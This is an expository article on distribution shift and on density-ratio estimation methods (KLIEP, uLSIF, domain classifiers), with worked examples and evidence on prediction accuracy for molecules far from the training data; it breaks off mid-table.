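# Accuracy under distribution shift, and density ratios as a test of which predictions to trust

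## Distribution shift, density ratios and the argument for using them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which learn from examples that pair an input (an email, a photograph, a row of census answers) with a label (spam, pedestrian, employed) and then assign labels to new inputs. Textbook methods assume that the training inputs and the new inputs come from the same probability distribution, but in practice these inputs often don't. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the examples of a spam filter whose user receives different mail from that in public training collections, and an image-processing system sent to a foreign region with different vegetation and light.

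The source distribution generated the training examples, and the target distribution generates the inputs the model is used on. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true label, and error is the remaining share. Both are averages over inputs, so a model's accuracy can differ between the source and the target. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. It was right for 70 percent of people in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland.

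An average drop of nine points can mean a large drop for some people and none for others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a diagnostic method that searches for subgroups in which performance has fallen a lot, after a domain expert has set how large a subgroup and how large a fall would matter. The search uses labels, but in many deployments labels from the target arrive late or never, while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Density ratios are appealing because they need only the inputs.

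### Kinds of shift

We can describe a joint distribution of inputs and labels by giving the distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given the input, which we will call the label link. We can also describe it by giving the distribution of labels and the distribution of inputs for each label. The common kinds of shift differ in which of these parts changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs ("covariates" in statistics) changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues use this definition in their 2009 collection, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and is then used at night, when brightness and contrast are different.

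Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, give the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but causes the same symptoms at both.

A label-link change, which papers call concept shift or Y|X shift, is a change in the probability of a label given the input. In the census example, people who give identical answers would be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, user behaviour and unrecorded factors as causes.

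Real shifts mix these kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) says that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute, and notes the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks. The mathematics of density ratios still starts from pure covariate shift, because the ratio gives an exact result in that case.

### The density ratio and the weighting identity

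Write s(x) for the density of the source at an input x, and t(x) for the density of the target. (For inputs that come in a finite number of types, read "probability" for "density".) The density ratio is

w(x) = t(x) / s(x).

If w(x) is 5, x is five times as common in the target as in the source. Some authors invert the ratio, but here a large value always means that the input is far from the source. "Far samples" are target inputs with a high ratio, and "close samples" are target inputs with a low one. The average of w(x) over the source is 1, because s(x)w(x) = t(x), which sums to 1. The target can therefore over-represent some inputs only by under-representing others.

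Suppose the inputs fall into three regions, and that within a region all inputs are alike as far as density and accuracy go.

| Region | Share of source | Share of target | w(x) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1/3 | 95% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 90% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5 | 70% |

On the source, the model is right 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 91 percent of the time. On the target, the same sum with the target shares gives 19 + 27 + 35 = 81 percent. The model's accuracy within each region is unchanged, so the ten-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, make the general point that performance measures average over the target's inputs, so performance can change even when the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't.

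Now suppose that nobody has labels from the target. The 81 percent is still within reach. Let r(x) be the model's error rate at input x, that is, the probability that the true label at x differs from the model's prediction. The target error is the sum (or the integral, for continuous inputs) of t(x) r(x) over all inputs. Multiply and divide each term by s(x):

target error = Σ t(x) r(x) = Σ s(x) [t(x) / s(x)] r(x) = Σ s(x) w(x) r(x).

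The last expression averages the error over the source, with each input's error multiplied by its ratio. In the example, the error rates are 5, 10 and 30 percent. The weighted source error is 0.6 × 1/3 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 × 30 = 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 percent, which matches the 81 percent accuracy.

The derivation rests on two assumptions. It used a single r(x) for both distributions, which is valid only if labels depend on inputs in the same way in both. Feng and Tian (2024) show this in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift, by splitting the ratio of the two joint distributions of inputs and labels into a factor for the inputs and a factor for the labels given the inputs. Under covariate shift, the second factor equals 1. The derivation also divided by s(x), and no weight can make up for an input that has zero density in the source, so the source must give some probability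 to every input that the target can produce. Bickel and colleagues attach this condition to their statement of the identity, which they credit to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the identity for any function of input and label whose average exists, so it applies to squared error or the harm from a wrong diagnosis as well as to accuracy. Practitioners usually apply it in training, where they weight each source example by its ratio so that the fitted model suits the target. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a few examples with very large ratios can dominate the weighted average and make it unstable. In the three-region example, a tenth of the source supplies 15 of the 19 points of weighted error.

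### Ratio, density and distance

Two quantities measure how strange an input x is better than the density ratio w(x) does: the source density s(x), which is low for inputs that are rare in training, and the distance from x to the nearest training example. Both often rank inputs differently than w(x) does.

A type of email that makes up one in a thousand messages in both the source and the target has a low source density but a ratio of exactly 1. Region C makes up a tenth of the source, so its inputs are not unusual in training, but their ratio is 5. A rule that flags low density would pick the rare email first, while a rule that flags high ratios would pick region C and not the email.

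Density also depends on how the inputs are written down. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, with source density 1 everywhere and target density 2x. The ratio of target to source density is then 2x, which is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. Now record z = x² instead of x, which loses no information because x is the square root of z. Squaring pushes small numbers together and spreads large ones apart, which divides both densities by 2x. The source density becomes 5 at the first point and about 0.56 at the second, while the target density becomes 1 everywhere. The ratios are still 0.2 and 1.8, because both densities were divided by the same factor. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, prove that the ratio stays the same under every invertible mapping.

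Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, an invertible re-encoding can give the data almost any chosen pattern of densities, so a common input can have low density and an unusual one high density. One of their examples is an image of 125 by 125 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that any viewer would call the exceptions. The exact density gives the white pixels the same score as the black ones and singles out a particular dark grey instead. Better density estimation would not help, because they already assume a perfect density model.

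Scoring inputs by their source density is equivalent to scoring them by density ratio and assuming that the target is uniform. Under that assumption, w(x) is a constant divided by s(x), so the inputs with the lowest source density are exactly those with the highest ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs as well as any score can, provided the unfamiliar ones are uniformly distributed. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the inputs are encoded. For example, if x is uniform, x² is not. The density ratio method uses a sample of the real target instead of assuming it is uniform.

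Distance to the nearest training example has the same weakness as density. In the example above, 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as 0.8 and 0.9, but after squaring, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.17. Le Lan and Dinh observe that straight-line distance between raw inputs such as pixels rarely follows differences in meaning. The distance to the nearest training example also shrinks as the training set grows, whereas w(x) is defined by the two distributions and doesn't depend on the number of samples.

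The protection against re-encoding covers only invertible mappings. People often compute ratios on a summary of the input, such as a neural network's internal features, which may give distinct inputs the same value. If regions A and C in the example are merged, the merged region holds 70 percent of both the source and the target. Its ratio is then 1, as is B's, so the ten-point loss of accuracy cannot be detected from the ratios. The invariance also applies only to the true ratio, not to estimates of it. Choi and colleagues exploit this by re-encoding the inputs so that the two distributions lie closer together, which makes the unchanged ratio easier to estimate.

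### Getting the ratio from a domain classifier

Estimating two densities and dividing one by the other is a poor way to find w(x), particularly when the inputs have many dimensions, because a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the ratio. Other methods estimate the ratio directly, including the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), which fits it to two unlabelled samples without estimating either density. The direct method that is easiest to understand turns the problem into classification.

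Pool m inputs from the source with n inputs from the target, and mark each with its origin. Then train a classifier to predict the origin from the input. This domain classifier never sees the labels of the original task. Let c(x) be the probability that an input x from the pool came from the target. The pool holds source inputs at x in proportion to m s(x), and target inputs in proportion to n t(x), so Bayes' rule gives

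c(x) = n t(x) / [m s(x) + n t(x)].

The odds of target against source are c(x) / [1 − c(x)], and substituting the formula leaves n t(x) / [m s(x)]. Hence

w(x) = (m / n) × c(x) / [1 − c(x)].

With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, region C contributes 100 from the source and 500 from the target, so a perfect domain classifier outputs 5/6 there and the odds are 5. With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, region C contributes 900 and 500, so the classifier's output falls to about 0.36 and the odds to 5/9. Multiplying these odds by m / n, which is now 9, gives a ratio of 5 again. Bickel and colleagues derive the formula this way, and stress that it replaces two densities over a possibly high-dimensional input with a probability for one yes-or-no variable.

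The identity holds for the perfect domain classifier. A trained classifier makes errors, and converting its output to odds magnifies them when c(x) is near 1. If the correct output is 0.99 and the trained classifier gives 0.9999, the error is less than one percentage point, but with samples of equal size the ratio rises from 99 to 9,999. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that where the source has very little mass, the error in the ratio can be arbitrarily large, however small the bound on the classifier's error.

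### The argument for flagging high ratios

The weighting identity concerns an average. The practice at issue here is different: it computes w(x) for single inputs in the target and treats the predictions with high values as doubtful. Its roots lie in outlier detection. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) compares a dataset under inspection with a reference dataset, and uses the ratio as an index of how outlying each sample is, an idea it credits to papers from 2009 and 2011. (It divides in the opposite direction, so its outliers score near zero.) An outlying input is not yet a wrongly predicted one. To get from the one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

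1. A model predicts unfamiliar inputs, meaning those with a high w(x), less accurately than familiar ones.
2. The label link is the same in the source and the target.
3. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate w(x) where it matters.
4. The differences in accuracy between groups with high and low ratios are large enough to sort single predictions.

If all four hold, a high estimated ratio is a reason to doubt the prediction.

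Premise 1 requires accuracy to fall as w(x) rises. This is plausible because training minimises error over the source, where region C counts for only a tenth, so a model that can't fit everything will tend to be less accurate there. But the definition of w(x) doesn't guarantee it. If the accuracies of A and C were swapped and every ratio stayed the same, the model would score 78.5 percent on the source and 88.5 percent on the target, and its best predictions would be where the ratio is highest. Feng and Tian give a case with no loss of accuracy, in which the truth is a linear relation plus noise and the model is also linear. Fitting the model to the source recovers the right coefficients, and its error on the target approaches the unavoidable noise as the sample grows. Also, w(x) is a relative quantity. If the source has a million examples, a hundred thousand come from region C, which may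 be plenty to learn from however common C is in the target.

Premise 2 is the covariate-shift assumption, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it. Suppose the label link changes in region B and accuracy there drops from 90 to 60 percent. The target accuracy falls to 72 percent, but the weighted source estimate stays at 81 percent and B's ratio stays at 1. Label shift causes a milder version of the same problem. Liu and Guo show that under label shift w(x) is an average of the label ratios, weighted by the probability of each label at x in the source. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of source patients and 30 percent of target patients. The ratio is then 3 for the sick and 7/9 for the healthy. For symptoms that meant a 50 percent chance of disease in the source, w(x) is about 1.9, which few people would treat as a warning, yet the chance of disease has risen to 79 percent. For flagging,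 the premise is somewhat stronger than necessary. A change in the label link does damage among close samples, but if it occurred only at far samples, a high ratio would be an even better warning than before.

Cai and colleagues use some labels from the target to split a loss of performance into three steps. The first step moves from the source inputs to a shared distribution, which puts its weight on inputs that are common in both source and target. The second keeps the shared inputs fixed and replaces the source's link between inputs and labels with the target's. The third moves from the shared inputs to the target inputs. In the original three-region example, with one natural choice of shared distribution, the ten-point loss divides into 3.4, zero and 6.6 points. With the change in region B, the loss is 19 points, of which the second step accounts for 11.7. The two links have to be compared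 on shared inputs because the source gives no evidence about labels for inputs it doesn't contain.

That requirement is called overlap, the extent to which the two distributions put probability on the same inputs, and premise 3 also depends on it. A high ratio usually means that the source distribution puts little probability near that input, so the ratios that matter most for flagging are estimated from the fewest source samples. Choi and colleagues work through an example with two bell curves of equal width. When the curves are far apart, the two samples hardly mix, and even a domain classifier of exactly the right form tends towards infinitely steep odds. The number of samples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the square of the separation. Feng and Tian describe the case of infinite ratios as not fixable in general. The harm from errors in the ratios depends on how they are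 used. Mistaking a ratio of 99 for 9,999 would badly distort a weighted average, but a flagging rule would mark the input either way. For flagging, the ratios must be in the right order, with no unfamiliar input ranked among the familiar ones.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because premise 1 can be true without it. In the original example, flagging region C covers half of the target inputs and catches 79 percent of the errors, though 70 percent of the flagged predictions are right. If the accuracies were instead 83, 82 and 80 percent, they would still fall as the ratio rises, and the target accuracy would still be about 81 percent. But flagging the same half of the inputs would catch only 53 percent of the errors, while flagging a random half would catch 50 percent on average.

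## How KLIEP estimates a density ratio

Premise 3 needs a method that estimates w(x) from two sets of unlabelled inputs. The obvious method is to estimate the target and source densities separately, then divide. Each density could be estimated with a kernel density estimator, for example, which places a small bell curve on each sample and averages the curves. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) points out that the number of samples a kernel density estimator needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

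Dividing then magnifies errors in the source density. Suppose the target density at some input is 0.1 and the source density is 0.02, so the ratio is 5. Overestimating the target density by 0.01 raises the estimated ratio to 5.5, while underestimating the source density by 0.01 raises it to 10. Estimating both densities is also unnecessary, because many different pairs of densities have the same ratio.

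### The objective and the constraint

KLIEP comes from a 2007 paper by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, who call the density ratio the "importance". The method assumes that the ratio is a weighted sum of b bumps:

ŵ(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + … + α_b K(x, c_b), where K(x, c) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²).

Each bump, called a Gaussian kernel, has height 1 at its centre c and fades with distance at a rate set by the width σ. The coefficients α can't be negative, because a ratio of densities can't be. The method picks up to 100 target inputs at random as centres. Sugiyama and colleagues preferred target inputs to source inputs because the ratio is high where the target is dense and the source is sparse, and approximating a function takes more bumps where it is high than where it is close to zero.

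Multiplying ŵ(x) by s(x) gives an estimate of the target density. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that bring this estimate as close as possible to t(x), as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Σ t(x) log [t(x) / (ŵ(x) s(x))] = Σ t(x) log [t(x) / s(x)] − Σ t(x) log ŵ(x).

The divergence is zero if the two densities agree and positive otherwise. Only the last term contains ŵ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log ŵ over the target. The n target inputs provide an estimate of that average:

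maximise (1/n) Σ log ŵ(x), summing over the target inputs.

On its own this has no maximum, because doubling every coefficient always raises it. But ŵ(x)s(x) has to sum to 1, as any density does, so the average of ŵ over the source must be 1. With m source inputs, the constraint is

(1/m) Σ ŵ(x) = 1, summing over the source inputs.

Maximizing the objective raises ŵ at target inputs, while the constraint fixes its average over source inputs. The best ŵ is therefore high where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare. The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

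### The three regions by hand

Now replace the bumps with three indicator functions, one for each region of the earlier example. The first is 1 in region A and 0 elsewhere, and the others do the same for B and C. The estimate ŵ then equals α_A everywhere in A, α_B in B and α_C in C. If the samples match the true shares exactly, the problem is to

maximise 0.2 log α_A + 0.3 log α_B + 0.5 log α_C, subject to 0.6 α_A + 0.3 α_B + 0.1 α_C = 1.

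Raising α_A a little increases the objective at the rate 0.2/α_A and uses up the constraint at the rate 0.6. At the maximum, the gain per unit of constraint must be the same for every region, or moving some weight from one region to another would help. Call this common value λ. Then

0.2/α_A = 0.6λ, 0.3/α_B = 0.3λ, and 0.5/α_C = 0.1λ.

If we multiply each equation by its coefficient and add them up, the left sides sum to 1, and the right sides sum to λ times the constraint, which is λ. So λ = 1, and each coefficient is the target fraction divided by the source fraction: 1/3, 1 and 5.

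The objective at this solution is 0.585. The less extreme values 0.5, 1 and 4 also satisfy the constraint but give only 0.555, and the more extreme values 1/6, 1 and 6 give 0.538.

With real samples, the solution is the ratio of the sample fractions. A sample of ten source inputs has a 35 percent chance of containing none from region C. The constraint would then put no limit on α_C, so the estimate would be infinite. Gaussian bumps reduce this problem, because source inputs near a region also count toward the constraint, but they don't remove it when overlap is poor.

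### The algorithm and the kernel width

Overlapping bumps have no such formula, so the algorithm has to search. It starts from positive coefficients and repeats four steps:

1. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction in which the objective rises fastest.
2. Return to the constraint by changing each coefficient in proportion to the average height of its bump over the source inputs.
3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.
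4. Rescale all the coefficients so that the average ratio over the source is 1 again.

The coefficients for regions A, B and C all start at 1, and the step size is 1. The objective rises fastest in the direction 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, so the first step raises the coefficients to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The second step subtracts 0.34, 0.17 and 0.06, in proportion to the source shares, which leaves 0.86, 1.13 and 1.44. This first pass lowers A's coefficient and raises C's. When the coefficients are 1/3, 1 and 5, the direction of fastest rise is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. These are the source shares, so the second step cancels the first and the coefficients stop changing.

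The estimate depends heavily on σ. Sugiyama and colleagues illustrated this in 2008 with 200 source inputs drawn from a bell curve centred at 1 and 1,000 target inputs drawn from a narrower one centred at 2. The true ratio rises from under 0.001 at the source's centre to about 15 at the target's centre. The estimate fluctuated strongly when σ was small but was too smooth when σ was large.

KLIEP chooses the width σ by cross-validation on the target inputs. It splits them into five parts, holds out each part in turn, fits the ratio on the other four parts and all the source inputs, and averages log ŵ over the held-out part. It keeps the width with the highest average score. (The text of both papers has "minimizes" here, but the 2007 pseudocode correctly takes the maximum.) A width that is too small scores poorly because some held-out inputs fall between the bumps, where ŵ is almost zero and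 log ŵ is a large negative number. The procedure needs no labels, and it never splits the source sample, which is often the smaller one.

Skipping this step can ruin the estimate. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, ran KLIEP on bank marketing records from two periods and on census records from five pairs of US states. They set the width with a common rule of thumb based on the median distance between samples, and deliberately didn't tune it. They summarized the results with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. As a fraction of the sample, it is the square of the average ratio divided by the average squared ratio. It is 35 percent in the three-region example and 100 percent if every ratio is 1. KLIEP's ratios gave about 97 percent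 on every dataset, so they were almost constant. Logistic regression gave between 9 and 28 percent. Nobody knows the true ratios for these data, so the more varied estimates may not be more accurate, but nearly constant ratios give a flagging rule very little basis for choosing which predictions to flag.

### Simulations

The 2007 and 2008 papers use the same main simulation. The source is a standard normal distribution, and the target is the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first coordinate, x₁, so the true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½). Sugiyama and colleagues drew 1,000 target inputs, and either 100 source inputs in 1 to 20 dimensions or 50 to 150 source inputs in ten dimensions. They repeated each setting 100 times. The error of the kernel density method rose sharply with the number of dimensions. KLIEP with cross-validation had significantly smaller errors than logistic regression with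 cross-validation, and in the 2008 analysis its errors were also significantly smaller than those of the kernel density method.

This is encouraging for premise 3, but the shift was mild (the effective sample size is 37 percent), and the simulation measured errors only at source inputs. Source inputs are the right places to check when the ratios will weight training examples, but a flagging rule uses the ratios at target inputs, including ones where there are few source examples nearby.

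The second set of experiments used nine standard prediction datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues created a shift by favouring high values of one randomly chosen input variable when they picked the 500 target samples, and drew 100 source samples from the rest. They trained models with and without density-ratio weights, and scaled the errors so that the average without weights was 1. On this scale, KLIEP's weights gave an average error of 0.94 in 2007 and 0.95 in 2008. Weights from dividing two density estimates gave 1.07, worse than ignoring the shift. KLIEP's gain ranged from 14 percent on one robot-arm dataset to 1 percent on two others.

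### When the estimate converges

Sugiyama and colleagues proved in 2008 that KLIEP's estimate converges as both samples grow. With a fixed set of basis functions (the bumps or indicators), the estimate's distance from the best ratio the model can express shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With bumps centred on the target samples, the estimate approaches the true ratio slightly more slowly, if the bumps can approximate it.

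The proofs require the source and the target to cover the same inputs, and the true ratio to stay between two positive constants. The basis functions must be bounded, none may have an average value near zero over the source, and the set of possible ratios must not be too complex. The main simulation breaks the bound on the ratio, because its true ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), has no upper limit. KLIEP can therefore work when the conditions are not met, but the proofs do not guarantee that it will.

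The error measure in the theorems, the squared difference between √ŵ and √w averaged over the source, also suits weighting better than flagging. Suppose a small region D holds 0.1 percent of the source and 2 percent of the target, so its ratio is 20. Estimating this ratio as 5 adds 0.005 to the average. Estimating region C's ratio as 4 instead of 5 adds slightly more, although only the mistake in D would change which inputs look most unfamiliar.

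The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) uses KLIEP to compare cholesterol and body-mass measurements between periods of a US health survey, and extends the convergence proof to several dimensions. For three or more dimensions, the bound on the error shrinks at the rate (log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may fall faster. The proof also assumes that the true ratio is itself a mixture of Gaussian bumps.

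### The log-linear variant

Yuta Tsuboi and colleagues published a faster variant in 2008. It models the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum:

ŵ(x) = exp(α₁φ₁(x) + … + α_b φ_b(x)) / Z,

where the φs are chosen features of the input and Z is the average of the numerator over the source inputs. The exponential is always positive, and dividing by Z satisfies the constraint automatically, so the coefficients can take any values. The objective becomes the average of the weighted sum over the target inputs, minus log Z. Target inputs affect it only through the average of each feature. The algorithm computes these averages once, so a larger target sample doesn't slow down the search.

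At the maximum, each feature has the same average in the weighted source sample as in the target sample. If one feature is age, the weighted source sample has the target's average age. With one indicator per region, the estimated ratios are again 1/3, 1 and 5.

The exponential form can overstate ratios at extreme inputs. In the main simulation, the single feature x₁ with a coefficient of 1 gives the exact ratio. If the estimated coefficient is 1.2, the ratio at x₁ = 5 is about 196 instead of 90.

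### Least squares, mean matching and logistic regression

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, fit the same sum of bumps by least squares. Their method, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), minimises the squared error averaged over the source:

½ Σ s(x) [ŵ(x) − w(x)]² = ½ Σ s(x) ŵ(x)² − Σ t(x) ŵ(x) + a constant.

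The unknown w(x) drops out because s(x)w(x) = t(x), so the remaining terms are averages over the two samples. LSIF keeps the coefficients non-negative, adds a penalty on their size and solves a quadratic program. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, allows negative coefficients and uses a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients. It solves one system of linear equations, then sets the negative coefficients to zero. It also has a formula for the cross-validation score, so the model doesn't have to be refitted for every held-out sample.

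The penalty can change the order of the ratios. With one indicator per region, uLSIF's solution is the target fraction divided by the sum of the source fraction and λ. If λ is 0.1, the three ratios become 0.29, 0.75 and 2.5 instead of 1/3, 1 and 5, which keeps them in the right order. But region D, with a true ratio of 20, gets 0.02 / 0.101, or about 0.2, so it looks like the most familiar region. Cross-validation may choose a smaller λ, but any penalty shrinks the ratios most where the source fraction is smallest.

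Kernel mean matching gives each source input its own weight, up to a cap, so that the average kernel features of the weighted source match those of the target. It estimates ratios only at source inputs, so it can't score a target input without an extension, and it has no built-in way to choose the kernel width. Logistic regression, the domain classifier described earlier, gives odds with the same exponential form as the log-linear model, but it minimises classification loss.

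These losses respond differently to large ratios. Suppose two regions each hold 1 percent of the source, and a method estimates their ratios as 4 and 40 when the true values are 5 and 50. Squared error penalises the second mistake 100 times as much as the first, because the error is ten times as large. KLIEP's penalty is proportional to the ratio, so it penalises the second mistake 10 times as much. For logistic regression with samples of equal size, the correct output in the second region is 0.980 and the mistaken one is 0.976, so the penalty is only about 1.2 times as large. A few inputs with very high ratios can therefore dominate a least-squares fit, while logistic regression penalises mistaking a ratio of 50 for 40 only slightly. Such a mistake matters when the ratios are weights in an average, but not when a rule would flag both values.

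Kanamori and colleagues also reran the experiments on the nine prediction datasets. The table combines their results with the penalties above.

| Method | How it finds the solution | Running time (uLSIF = 1) | Prediction error (no weights = 1) | Penalty at ratio 50 relative to ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | repeated small steps | 3.64 | 0.95 | 10 |
| uLSIF | one linear system | 1.00 | 0.96 | 100 |
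| Kernel mean matching | quadratic program | 3.50 | 1.17 | 100, with capped weights |
| Logistic regression | repeated small steps | 3.27 | 1.07 | 1.2 |

Kernel mean matching did poorly in large part because Kanamori and colleagues set the kernel width by the median distance. Sugiyama and colleagues got 0.98 on the same datasets with the best of three reported widths. uLSIF is the better choice where speed matters, since it is nearly as accurate as KLIEP and takes about a quarter of the time.

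### From a ratio to a score for one input

Once the coefficients are fixed, the ratio at an input is the sum of the bumps' heights there, each multiplied by its coefficient. Suppose a fitted model with one input variable has bumps of width 1 at 2 and 3, with coefficients 4 and 1. The ratio is 4.4 at an input of 2.5 and 0.55 at an input of 0. A flagging rule would sort the target inputs by this ratio and mark the highest.

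An input at 8 is far from both bumps, so its ratio is about 0.000004, and the rule would wrongly treat it as extremely familiar. KLIEP's objective discourages such low ratios at the target inputs used in fitting, but not at inputs that arrive later. The score is therefore meaningful only for inputs that resemble those target inputs.

Outlier detection avoids this problem by inverting the ratio. Shohei Hido and co-workers call their approach inlier-based outlier detection because it starts with a dataset that contains only regular samples. Kanamori and colleagues divide the density of this dataset by the density of the dataset under inspection, so a low value marks an outlier. They centre their bumps on regular samples, so an input far from all of them scores near zero, as an outlier should. The inverted ratio is also easier to estimate. If 99 percent of the inspected data are regular, it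 can't exceed 1/0.99, whereas the usual ratio can be very large at an outlier.

They tested this on twelve classification datasets, treating one class as regular and hiding a few samples of the other class among new regular ones. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random regular sample, so chance gives 0.5. KLIEP averaged 0.685, uLSIF 0.661 and logistic regression 0.530, while the best of three established outlier detectors averaged 0.629. KLIEP's results ranged from 0.90 on one dataset to slightly below chance on two others. Density ratios were competitive with the other detectors but often weak.

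For images, the choice of features made a large difference. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, created 80 shifts in a collection of celebrity photographs. For each one they restricted the training images by a single attribute, such as glasses, so that the test images included a kind of face missing from training. They replaced the sum of bumps with a neural network and trained it with a KLIEP loss. In the direction used here, the loss is the average of ŵ over the source minus the average of log ŵ over the target, which has its minimum at the true ratio. (Their main text inverts the ratio, so low values mark outliers, but the supplement that reports these experiments does not.)

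KLIEP reached an AUC of 0.57 when applied to the images themselves, and 0.80 when applied to features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The features alone were not enough to produce the higher AUC, since a standard outlier detector using them reached only 0.54. These AUCs measure how well a score finds new kinds of image. Olson and colleagues did not test whether a classifier was more likely to mislabel the images with high ratios.

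## How accuracy differs between close and far target samples

According to premise 1, a model is less accurate on target samples with a high w(x). The direct test is to sort labelled target samples by their estimated ratio, divide them into groups and compare the model's accuracy across groups. Hardly anyone seems to have published this test. Many more studies use the distance or similarity to the nearest training example. In chemistry, this idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Robert Sheridan and colleagues, who found that models predict a molecule's properties more accurately when the training set contains a similar molecule.

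### Molecules

Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no entries recording which small arrangements of atoms it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of arrangements they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 arrangements, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a neural network to predict 11 toxic effects, such as mutations in bacteria and interference with the oestrogen receptor. They grouped similar molecules into clusters and put each whole cluster into the training, validation or test set, so that the test set would contain few near-copies of training molecules. The median test molecule had a similarity of 0.47 to its closest training molecule, compared with 0.73 under a random split. They sorted the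 2,970 test molecules by this similarity and divided them into quarters. The table gives the AUC for each quarter. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random molecule with the effect than to a random one without it.

| Toxic effect | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 11 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
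| Oestrogen receptor, binding domain | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Heart potassium channel | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mutations in bacteria | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Heat-shock response | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Aryl hydrocarbon receptor | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mitochondrial membrane | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

On average, the model puts 23 percent of pairs in the wrong order in the least similar quarter of molecules and 14 percent in the most similar quarter. Its probabilities are also more reliable for more similar molecules: the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies falls from 0.13 to about 0.08. Between the least and most similar quarters, the AUC rises for 8 of the 11 effects but is lower for the other 3, and it rises from each quarter to the next for only one effect. Two oestrogen-receptor tests and the heart potassium channel account for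 about 70 percent of the rise in mean AUC.

Some of the exceptions are probably noise, because few molecules in each quarter have a given effect. Over the whole test set, the 95 percent confidence interval for the aryl hydrocarbon receptor runs from 0.81 to 0.90, and a quarter of the data would give an interval about twice as wide. Noise of that size could explain much of the fall from 0.94 to 0.82. The steep rise for the oestrogen receptor's binding domain may also be partly noise, since its interval is even wider. Strømme and colleagues recommend using similarity to audit groups of molecules and as an extra warning for single molecules, but not as a rule for accepting or rejecting predictions.

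Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms*, found a larger effect. Their models predict the concentration at which a molecule halves a protein's activity. For EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block, they split 4,361 molecules at random and tested five models on 873 of them. The best model had a mean absolute error of 0.60 powers of ten, a factor of 4 in concentration. For the 16 test molecules with a similarity below 1/3, the error was 1.30, a factor of 20. These 16 barely affect the overall error, because 88 percent of the test molecules have a similarity above 2/3.

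Sixteen molecules is a small sample, so the team wrote an algorithm that picks a test set with roughly equal numbers of molecules in each of three similarity ranges. The next table shows the same model's mean absolute error on three other proteins, with each cell averaged over 244 to 342 molecules.

| Protein | Similarity below 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Above 2/3 |
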